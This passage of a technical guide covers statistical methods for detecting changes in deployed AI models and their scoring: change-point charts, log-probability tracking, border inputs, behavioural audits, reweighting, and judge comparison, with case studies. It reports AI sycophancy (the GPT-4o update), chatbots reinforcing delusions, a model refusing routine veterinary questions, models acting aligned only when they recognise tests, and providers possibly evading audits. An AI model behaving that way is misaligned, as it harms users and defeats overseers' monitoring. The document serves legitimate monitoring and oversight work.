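Limiting the total risk of a false alarm to 5% over an unlimited period makes this method slow. If the rate rises to 2.4% on day 41, the sum typically takes about five weeks to cross the boundary, compared with ten days for the live chart, which is set to allow a false alarm every few years. If the same rise comes after day 200, the wait is about eight weeks, because the boundary has grown from about 18 standard deviations to 43. The sum also climbs faster after a long quiet period, which keeps the predictions close to the old average, but not by enough to offset the higher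 boundary. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) instead use estimates from a moving window of recent readings, which perform better in their simulations when the change comes late.

The software package strucchange can test a finished record, monitor new readings and date the changes. For a monitor that runs indefinitely, the live chart is usually the better alarm. The slower boundary suits a period with a strict limit on false alarms, such as the first weeks after an update that would be disruptive to withdraw by mistake.

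## Testing the model with fixed questions

A break in the assistant's flag rate could come from the system or from the people using it. A fixed question set helps the operator tell which. The operator sends the same prompts to the system repeatedly, so changes in user traffic can't affect the result. If the replies change, something has changed in the served system, meaning the model or anything else the provider puts between a request and its reply.

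The system behind a model name can change while the name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a public name refers to a configuration of weights, standing instructions, filters, software and hardware, and that providers update these parts on their own schedules. OpenAI's replies include a code meant to identify the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months and found no name stable enough to rely on, not even the dated versions that customers use to avoid changes.

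*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a change in the answers given under one Claude model name, although Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind that name. One component of the measured bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions. An average over all the questions could have hidden these changes.

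### The two-sample problem

Suppose the operator saved the assistant's replies to 25 prompts in March and collects new replies to the same prompts in June. Even an unchanged model would word many replies differently. The operator therefore has to decide whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution, which statisticians call a two-sample problem.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the replies. It counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). If the model hasn't changed, a March reply should resemble a June reply as much as it resembles another March reply. The distance between the samples is

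$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are old replies, $z$ and $z'$ are new ones, and $k$ is the number of matching positions. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If two old replies agree at 12 positions on average, two new ones also at 12, and an old and a new one at 9, the distance is $12+12-18=6$.

A permutation test shows whether chance could produce that distance. The operator pools the old and new replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. The operator repeats this a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the observed one.

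Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered in known ways, for example by storing the weights less precisely, which saves money. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level. When a model had been briefly fine-tuned on computer code, the test could also detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so the questions need not concern the subject of the change.

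They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so they could run the original for comparison. Eleven of the endpoints differed from the original. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The shuffling treats all replies from one period as interchangeable, so if the operator collected every March reply on one afternoon, ordinary variation between days can look like a change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day. For every model, answers from consecutive days differed more than answers from two runs on the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the questions about presidential actions. Part of this gap may come from the order of the questions, which also changed daily.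 A baseline for fixed questions should still cover several days, for the same reason a null test should.

### Log-probability tracking

Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the reply. These logarithms contain much more information than the chosen token. If an update lowers a token's probability from 37% to 30%, an operator who sees only the chosen token needs nearly 800 replies from before the update and as many from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. An operator who can see the logarithm move from −1.0 to −1.2 may need only a handful of readings.

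Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this to get a sample from each period, such as ten replies from before a date and ten from after it.
3. If a token is missing from a reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
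4. Average each token's log probability within each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|,$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are the averages for token $i$.

5. Shuffle the replies between the periods many times to find how often chance gives an $S$ at least as large.

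The averaging and shuffling are necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Other customers' requests affect how the server groups its calculations, which changes the rounding. Suppose one token's readings are −1.02, −1.00 and −0.98 before an update and −1.21, −1.20 and −1.19 after it. There are twenty ways to divide the six readings into two groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference this large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, the lowest possible with three readings in each sample. With ten readings in each sample, there are 184,756 ways to divide them, so the p-value can fall to about 0.00001.

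To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark of small modifications. They altered each of five open models in 58 ways, by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They compared their method with the test by Gao and colleagues and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of asking each question hourly |
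|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Test by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

AUC here is the chance that a modified model gives a larger test statistic than an unmodified one. The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. The saving is more than two-thousandfold, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap. The advantage of log-probability tracking was clearest for the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions were reliable only when at least one in 16 was removed, and the test by Gao and colleagues only when at least half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model far less than ordinary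 fine-tuning with the same number of examples.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At that pace, an ordinary 5% test would raise more than one false alarm per endpoint per day. Instead, they compared the 24 hourly readings before each moment with the 24 after it, and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They calculated the average and standard deviation over the last 100 values.

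Each threshold prevents false alarms that the other would allow. On a very steady endpoint, a shift of 12 standard deviations may be trivial, and the fixed threshold filters it out. On an erratic endpoint, $S$ may often exceed 1.0 without any lasting change, and the relative threshold prevents those alarms. The relative threshold is as high as 12 standard deviations because the estimated standard deviation can easily be much too small. Successive values of $S$ share 47 of their 48 readings, so a hundred of them contain only about two independent comparisons.

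The rule is also much less sensitive than the test in the benchmark. For $S$ to reach 1.0, the listed probabilities must typically change by a factor of about 2.7. Because the rule compares neighbouring days, a change that a provider phases in over several weeks may never trigger it. A moving baseline has the same weakness.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were on models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. The rule flagged none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

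Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 alarms were real changes, or how many real changes the rule missed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The benchmark's accuracy can't be used to estimate the accuracy of the field results, because they came from a different rule.

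Many endpoints also don't support the method. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 164 returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to detect changes without log probabilities. At temperature 0 a model should always choose the most likely token, so most prompts give the same first token every time, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't alter it. But on a few prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding determines which one is chosen, and the answer varies. Even a tiny change to the model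 can break the tie, after which only one of the answers appears.

They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change falls to zero on ordinary prompts but grows without limit on exact ties, for almost any change. Exact ties should practically never occur in theory, but limited numerical precision makes near-ties common enough to find by trial. The monitor sends many short prompts three times each, keeps those that give more than one answer, and samples each of these 50 times as a baseline. For each later check, it sends five of the kept prompts three times each.

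Fifteen one-token answers, three to each of five border inputs, can reveal that a model has changed. If both answers to a border input are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row with probability 1/4. It does so on all five prompts with probability $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand. If a change breaks all five ties, so that the model always gives the same answer to each prompt, this result is certain. An hourly monitor that raised an alarm whenever it saw this result would still raise a false alarm about every six weeks, so it is better to require the new pattern of answers to persist before raising one.

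On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other method that used only output text reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Tracking log-probabilities was still somewhat better where they were available.

A search of 1,000 prompts found border inputs on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints, and a longer search that included models that must reason before they answer found them on 78%. In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then stayed far from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. The provider of one of them, Together AI, had announced that it was redirecting requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely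 different one, which directly confirms that change.

Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. These endpoints were among the cheapest on the market and the detection rule was different, so the higher rate isn't evidence that changes have become more common.

### Harmless changes and harmful ones

These methods show that something changed, but not whether the change matters. In the log-probability study, one suspected change at the provider Chutes altered the decoded tokens while the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

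*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests from a fixed question set every few hours, converts the replies into embeddings, and compares their distribution with the baseline. It accumulates evidence over time, as a betting test does. In controlled trials, it detected a swapped model, a new version, different server software and less precise weights at the first check after the change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

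In December 2025 this monitor raised an alarm about a model at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but the change may not have mattered to a customer. *You've Changed* takes a similar approach using linguistic and psychological features of the text, and it would also leave the customer unsure whether a detected change matters.

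The size of a statistical difference is only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints' replies explained 39% of the variance in the gap between their success rates. Two poor versions of a model can fail in entirely different ways, so the distance between their replies is large even though their success rates are the same.

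These tests can also miss important changes. If a provider shortens replies by making the model stop earlier, the first token may stay the same. Sending "x" through the API would not have detected Claude Code's length limits.

### An audit of one behaviour

To find out whether a particular behaviour has changed, the operator has to score it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) combines scoring with a betting test. Each prompt goes to both the baseline model and the current one, and a scorer rates both replies from 0 to 1 on, for example, toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier pairs, bets on how the two scores will differ. It starts with $1, and the test reports a change when the money reaches $20. This threshold keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5% however long the test runs.

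The operator can also set a tolerance $\epsilon$ for differences too small to matter. The test then has to decide between

$$H_0: D \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: D > \epsilon,$$

where $D$ is the largest average difference that any allowed betting function can find between the two sets of scores. If $\phi$ is the network's function, and $b$ and $b'$ are the scores of the old and new replies, each pair multiplies the money by

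$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

When the true difference is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$. The bettor therefore can't expect to profit from a difference the operator has decided to accept.

A tolerance can make the test much less sensitive. Suppose the scorer only flags replies or passes them, and the flag rate on the assistant's test questions doubles from 2% to 4%. Suppose also that the flags are independent and the bettor knows the best bet from the start. With no tolerance, the money typically reaches $20 after about 860 pairs. With $\epsilon = 0.002$, which accepts a change of roughly 0.2 percentage points, it takes about 2,000 pairs. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, the charge for the tolerance exceeds the winnings, so the money tends to shrink and the test will probably never detect the doubling. An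 operator who monitors uncommon behaviour should simulate the test with a proposed tolerance before relying on it.

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change in toxicity, with $\epsilon = 0$. They fine-tuned three aligned models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. Within 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions closest to the original. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

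The researchers set the tolerance by measuring a difference they considered acceptable. For toxicity, this was the distance of 0.0038 between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. They then trained a separate version of Llama 3 on each of five groups of apparently unrelated tasks, and the test found a change in toxicity in all five. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was further from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An operator who audited only the behaviour that an update was meant to affect would have missed these changes.

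For translation, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and Llama 3 with a few worked examples added. The examples raised its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model trained to follow instructions, scored 0.297, and the test distinguished it from Llama 3 in nearly all of 32 trials after only 100 prompts. Switching to Aya improved the translations, so the operator has to check the scores after an alarm to learn whether the system got better or worse.

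The audit needs a trustworthy scorer, enough prompts that bring out the behaviour, and answers from the old model. A customer whose provider may withdraw that model has to save the answers in advance. Richter and colleagues warn that the audit isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only in response to a particular trigger.

### One model name, two months apart

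*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026), the study of ChatGPT-5 mentioned earlier, shows how large an unannounced change in behaviour can be. It tested how chatbots respond to users who show signs of mania or believe in conspiracies. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders marked every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

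They compared their results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, for the same 14 openings. Both tests accessed the model through the API under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, but the ratio had roughly reversed by October.

A change in GPT-5 itself is a more likely explanation for the reversal than a change in the simulated user or the grading, because Kirgis and colleagues made the same comparison for ChatGPT-4o, and its results were roughly the same in both months. But this is one comparison between two dates, with 14 conversations at each, so it can't show when the change happened or how much the results vary from week to week.

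According to OpenAI's documentation, the name pointed to the version of GPT-5 currently used in ChatGPT, so the model behind it could change. Even so, the API was an imperfect substitute for the product. In October, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 showed slightly less through the API. An operator should therefore test the product as customers use it with at least some of the fixed questions.

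### Behaviour that nobody asked about

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

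None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, but that work wasn't part of its release process. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

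Ten times as many questions about mathematics, coding and dangerous requests would have measured the model's performance in those areas more precisely but still missed the flattery. A test for any change would have raised an alarm on the first day, but OpenAI already knew it had changed the model. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see from early use that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

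OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, which will help detect it. Finding behaviour that nobody has thought of yet requires reading the replies without a fixed list of faults. The operator can give experienced testers old and new replies to the same prompts without saying which are which, or ask a language model to propose differences, as Zhou and colleagues did with clinical notes. If reviewers can consistently tell the versions apart, they can describe the difference and the operator can write questions to measure it. It also seems wise to let testers delay a release over a vague concern, since such concerns were the only warning OpenAI had before the launch.

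### Long conversations

Most fixed questions need only one reply, but some faults develop over many turns. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over 20 turns. ChatGPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn, while ChatGPT-5 did so less often at first and most often near the end, when the simulated user was more deeply involved. A test that stopped after a few turns would have favoured ChatGPT-4o. One grader noted a ChatGPT-4o conversation that calmed the user for the first five turns, then escalated rapidly after about the seventh.

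Long tests need many replies because the turns of one conversation depend on each other, so each conversation counts as only one observation. For ChatGPT-5 in the chat interface, the average escalation score was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations. If that spread stays the same, detecting a doubling of the average with 80% power takes about 39 conversations before the change and 39 after, or some 1,560 replies. Only the opening message is fixed. The simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes, so the operator must also keep the simulated user's model and instructions unchanged. Real users often talk for far longer than 20 turns, and their chatbot may remember earlier sessions, which Kirgis and colleagues did not test.

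### Questions that look like tests

Models can often recognise a test. If a model behaves well whenever it does, the fixed questions may give the same results before and after an update that changed how it treats real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. It also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a misaligned model was given further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then looked aligned in chat tests but remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. That can happen without any strategy on the model's part, because the test resembles the training.

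Kaplan looked for signs that models in the drift study behaved differently because they recognised the questions as tests. Two AI judges rated how much the questions resembled tests, giving an average of 6 out of 7. But among the 30 questions about self-interest, answers to those that looked most like tests drifted as much as answers to the others. In most conditions, the models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning on 11 to 15% of questions. These results are mildly reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and if every question looks like a test, comparing them reveals little about how models behave in real use. Including anonymised requests from real conversations would give a better comparison.

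The provider can also easily recognise a test such as an hourly request consisting of the letter "x". Ristea and Mavroudis consider a provider that tunes an updated system to give the old answers to questions an auditor is likely to use. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such evasion could leave inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. There is no evidence in these studies that a provider has done this. It is still sensible for a regulator to keep some questions secret and send them from ordinary customer accounts, so that they don't stand out from normal traffic.

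### Combining a cheap test with a broad one

Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a first check that can trigger a fuller investigation. The assistant's operator could run it every hour, or use border inputs if the provider doesn't return log probabilities. Once a week, the operator could run a broader set of perhaps 1,100 scored questions about refusals, dangerous requests, sycophancy and task success, along with some long conversations. At $12 per million tokens, 1,100 replies of 300 tokens cost about $4, excluding the cost of scoring. If every question tested the same behaviour, a set of this size could detect a rise in its rate from 2% to 4%, but dividing the questions among four behaviours would make the set much less sensitive to changes in each.

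If the hourly test raises an alarm, the operator runs the broad set immediately. The weekly runs are necessary even without alarms, because the old model may be gone by the time an alarm is raised, and only replies collected earlier can show how it behaved. The weekly runs can also detect changes in the product's instructions that a one-token test of the API can't. They should cover every setting that customers use, since Kaplan's 75% harmful model looked normal with reasoning on and clearly misaligned with it off.

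An hourly test also helps the operator date a change. It usually detects a large shift in log probabilities within a day, while the flag rate alone can leave the date uncertain by weeks. Because the date of the hourly alarm doesn't come from the flag rate, the operator can treat it as known in advance in a Chow test on the flag rate, which needs less evidence than a search over all dates.

Using the cheap test to trigger the broad set works only if the endpoint is steady enough for an alarm to be informative. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model at the provider DeepInfra detected a change, while checks of the same model served by its developer, Moonshot, detected none. The cheap test would be of little use as a trigger on an endpoint like DeepInfra's. A customer there could instead run the broad set more often, spreading each run over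 several days so that the baseline includes the variation, or move to a steadier provider.

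## Separating changed users and changed scoring from a changed model

Suppose the assistant still answers the fixed questions as it did in March, but the flag rate on live traffic has settled at 2.4%, up from 2.0%. A change in the mix of requests could explain the whole rise.

Suppose 75% of requests are everyday ones, such as recipes and emails, and the scorer flags 1% of the replies. The other 25% are medical questions, with a flag rate of 5%. Together they give

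$$0.75\times1\% + 0.25\times5\% = 2.0\%.$$

If medical questions grow to 35% of traffic, the overall rate becomes $0.65\times1\% + 0.35\times5\% = 2.4\%$, even though the assistant handles each kind of request as well as before. If the shares instead stay the same and the flag rate on medical questions rises to 6.6%, the overall rate is also 2.4%. An analyst therefore can't tell from the overall rate alone whether the users or the assistant's answers changed.

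Sorting requests by type can quickly distinguish a change in users from a change in the model. In a daily sample of 2,000 requests, chance alone moves a type's 25% share by about one percentage point, so a jump to 35% is obvious on the first day. The CUSUM chart on the flag rate takes about ten days to detect the same change.

To divide a change between the two sources, let $w_g$ be the share of requests in group $g$ and $r_g$ its flag rate, with 0 for the baseline period and 1 for the new one. Then

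$$R_1-R_0=\sum_g (w_{g1}-w_{g0})\,r_{g0}+\sum_g w_{g1}\,(r_{g1}-r_{g0}).$$

The first sum is the effect of the changed mix, and the second is the effect of changed rates within groups. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this decomposition in 1955, and Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder applied a regression version to wage gaps in 1973. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) notes that the original form of the regression version assumes a linear relationship between people's characteristics and the outcome. Sorting requests into groups avoids that assumption.

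The formula measures the effect of the changed mix using the old flag rates. Using the new rates is equally legitimate and can give a different answer. Suppose medical questions grow to 35% while an update raises the flag rate on everyday requests to 4% and lowers it on medical ones to 2%. At the old rates, the changed mix adds 0.4 points to the total. At the new rates, it subtracts 0.2. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show that this choice can also reverse the conclusion in real data. An operator should calculate both and distrust the split if the results differ in sign.

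### Reweighting new traffic to match the old

Reweighting shows what the flag rate would have been if the mix of requests hadn't changed. If medical questions have grown from 25% to 35% of requests, the operator counts each medical reply as 0.25/0.35, or 0.71 of a reply, and each everyday one as 0.75/0.65, or 1.15. If only the mix has changed, the reweighted rate returns to 2.0%. Epidemiologists reweight by age in the same way when they compare death rates in a young population and an old one.

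Grouping requests by many characteristics, such as topic, language, length and customer type, makes the groups too small. The operator can instead train a classifier to tell baseline requests from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a request an 80% chance of being new, such requests are four times as common as before, so each should get a weight of one quarter.

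Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a classifier of this kind to compare the two periods only on traffic they have in common. Each old request counts in proportion to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new request in proportion to the probability that it is old. A kind of request that occurs in only one period therefore counts for almost nothing. With $S$ for this shared traffic, the change splits into three parts:

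$$R_1 - R_0 = \underbrace{(R_0^S - R_0)}_{\text{mix, old to shared}} + \underbrace{(R_1^S - R_0^S)}_{\text{changed rates}} + \underbrace{(R_1 - R_1^S)}_{\text{mix, shared to new}}$$

$R_0^S$ and $R_1^S$ are the old and new flag rates on the shared traffic. The table applies the formula to three ways the assistant's rate could rise by 0.4 points.

| What happened | Mix, old to shared | Changed rates | Mix, shared to new |
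|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions grow to 35% of traffic | 0.18 | 0 | 0.22 |
| The flag rate on medical questions rises to 6.6% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A games company starts sending role-play requests, which become 10% of traffic and have a flag rate of 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Reweighting fails in the third case because the baseline contains no role-play, so it can't show whether 6% is normal for such requests or whether the assistant has become worse at them. The calculation puts the whole 0.4 points under "mix" only because the remaining traffic hasn't changed. If the old version is still available, the operator can send it a sample of the role-play requests and score the replies. Otherwise, the operator needs a separate baseline for the new traffic.

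Reweighting also makes the rate noisier when a group nearly disappears. If medical questions fell from 25% of traffic to 1%, the sample would contain about 20 a day, each counting as 25 replies. Sampling noise in the reweighted rate would then have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, four times the usual figure.

Rates within groups can also change when the model hasn't. Medical users may start asking about overdoses instead of colds, and reweighting corrects only for differences that the operator has measured. The model can itself alter the mix of requests. If it starts refusing more often, users rephrase and try again, which adds more requests of the kind it refuses to the log. Grouping conversations by their first message avoids most of this effect.

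*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find groups when nobody has defined them in advance. The method turns the baseline texts into embeddings, divides these into clusters, and tracks the share of new texts nearest to each cluster. In the paper's tests, sensitivity improved little beyond six to ten clusters. Because the clusters stay fixed, a text on a completely new topic is counted in the closest existing cluster, so an operator should also track how far new requests lie from the centre of their cluster.

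### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

The pandemic tested many deployed AI systems in this way at once, including the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many.

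In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression against records from four health systems. They aligned each hospital's records to the date of its first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
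| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. That share had stayed at 9 or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case, so a monitor would have had a steady baseline.

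Wong and colleagues write that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share. If none of the patients who stayed away would have caused an alert, cancellations alone would have raised the share to 14%, the same 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients. The rise from 14% to 21% comes from 410 additional alerts a day, which cancellations can't explain. The hospitals must also have had more patients whose condition the model scored as likely sepsis. Together, these changes in the patients can explain the higher share without any change to the software.

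The share began to rise in the first week, while the number of alerts was still slightly below normal, so a hospital that monitored only the number would have noticed the change later. The share alone wouldn't have shown how much extra work the nurses had. It makes sense to chart both, together with the number of patients.

Wong and colleagues didn't assess accuracy, so we don't know whether the additional alerts were correct. Reweighting could have corrected for the missing surgical patients, but not for the COVID-19 patients, who had no counterpart in the records from 2019. Even a correct alert might have been unhelpful, since many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

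### A new answer format that looked like lost ability

Scoring can also make a changed model look worse than it is. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked for solutions to 50 easy programming problems and sent each reply directly to an automatic judge, which accepted it only if it ran and passed the problem's tests. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

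The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which display neatly in a chat window but stop the code from running. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, criticised the first version of the paper for counting this against the model without checking whether the code was correct. A later version also gives results with the extra text removed.

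| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reply as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, reply as delivered | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

The same replies can show a large drop or an improvement, depending on the scoring rule. The improvement is less certain because, with only 50 problems, the rise from 52% to 70% is just under two standard errors, while the drop from 52% to 10% is about five.

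In the other disputed test, the model had to say whether a number was prime. The first version of the paper used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the usual guess had changed.

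Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because they had excluded composites with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts, and about 95% of composites in the range tested have such a factor. The March version could apparently recognise easy composites but not hard ones.

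Most of the fall in accuracy came from the model no longer following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, accuracy was 60% in March and 51% in June, a gap of 9 points instead of 33.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires in its long initial training, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning changes often and cheaply. They are right that the paper didn't show a loss of capability, but they also point out that a change in behaviour can hurt users just as much. A company whose software ran GPT-4's replies directly as code would have seen most of them fail in June. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou says it is very difficult to tell in general whether either model is getting better or worse. An operator can avoid this argument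 by keeping two scores, one for whether the reply works as delivered and one for whether its content is right.

### Checking the scorer with stored replies

In the GPT-4 case, the scoring rule stayed the same and the replies changed. When the scorer may have changed, the operator can have it rescore stored replies. Those replies are fixed, so any lasting difference in their labels must come from the scorer.

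Suppose the provider of the assistant's AI judge replaces it, and the flag rate rises from 2.0% to 2.4% in the same week. The operator takes 10,000 replies from before the change, five days' worth, and has the new judge score them. The old judge flagged 200 and the new one flags 240. If these figures came from two separate samples, the difference would be just short of significant. But they come from the same replies, and a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 makes use of that. It ignores every reply on which the judges agree. If 40 replies have a flag only from the old judge and 80 only from the new one, the statistic is

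$$\frac{(80-40)^2}{80+40} \approx 13.3,$$

far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. If the judges were equally strict, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split as uneven as 80 to 40 would be very rare. Random inconsistency in a judge adds disagreements in both directions, so it doesn't bias the test.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of this test to compare a model before and after a cost-saving change. With paired scores, the test could confirm accuracy drops as small as 0.3%. This version tests only for deterioration. An operator checking a scorer should test for changes in both directions, since a more lenient scorer is at least as dangerous as a stricter one.

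The operator should also have the old judge score some new replies, if it is still available. If it flags 2.0% of them, the new judge accounts for the entire rise. If it flags 2.4%, the assistant or its users have changed as well. When a change of scorer is planned, the operator can get these figures most easily by having both judges score the same live replies for an overlap period. Two weeks would give 28,000 double-scored replies, with about 340 disagreements, and would cover each day of the week twice. The new judge may be stricter on only one topic, so the operator should check the disagreements by topic before treating the difference as constant.

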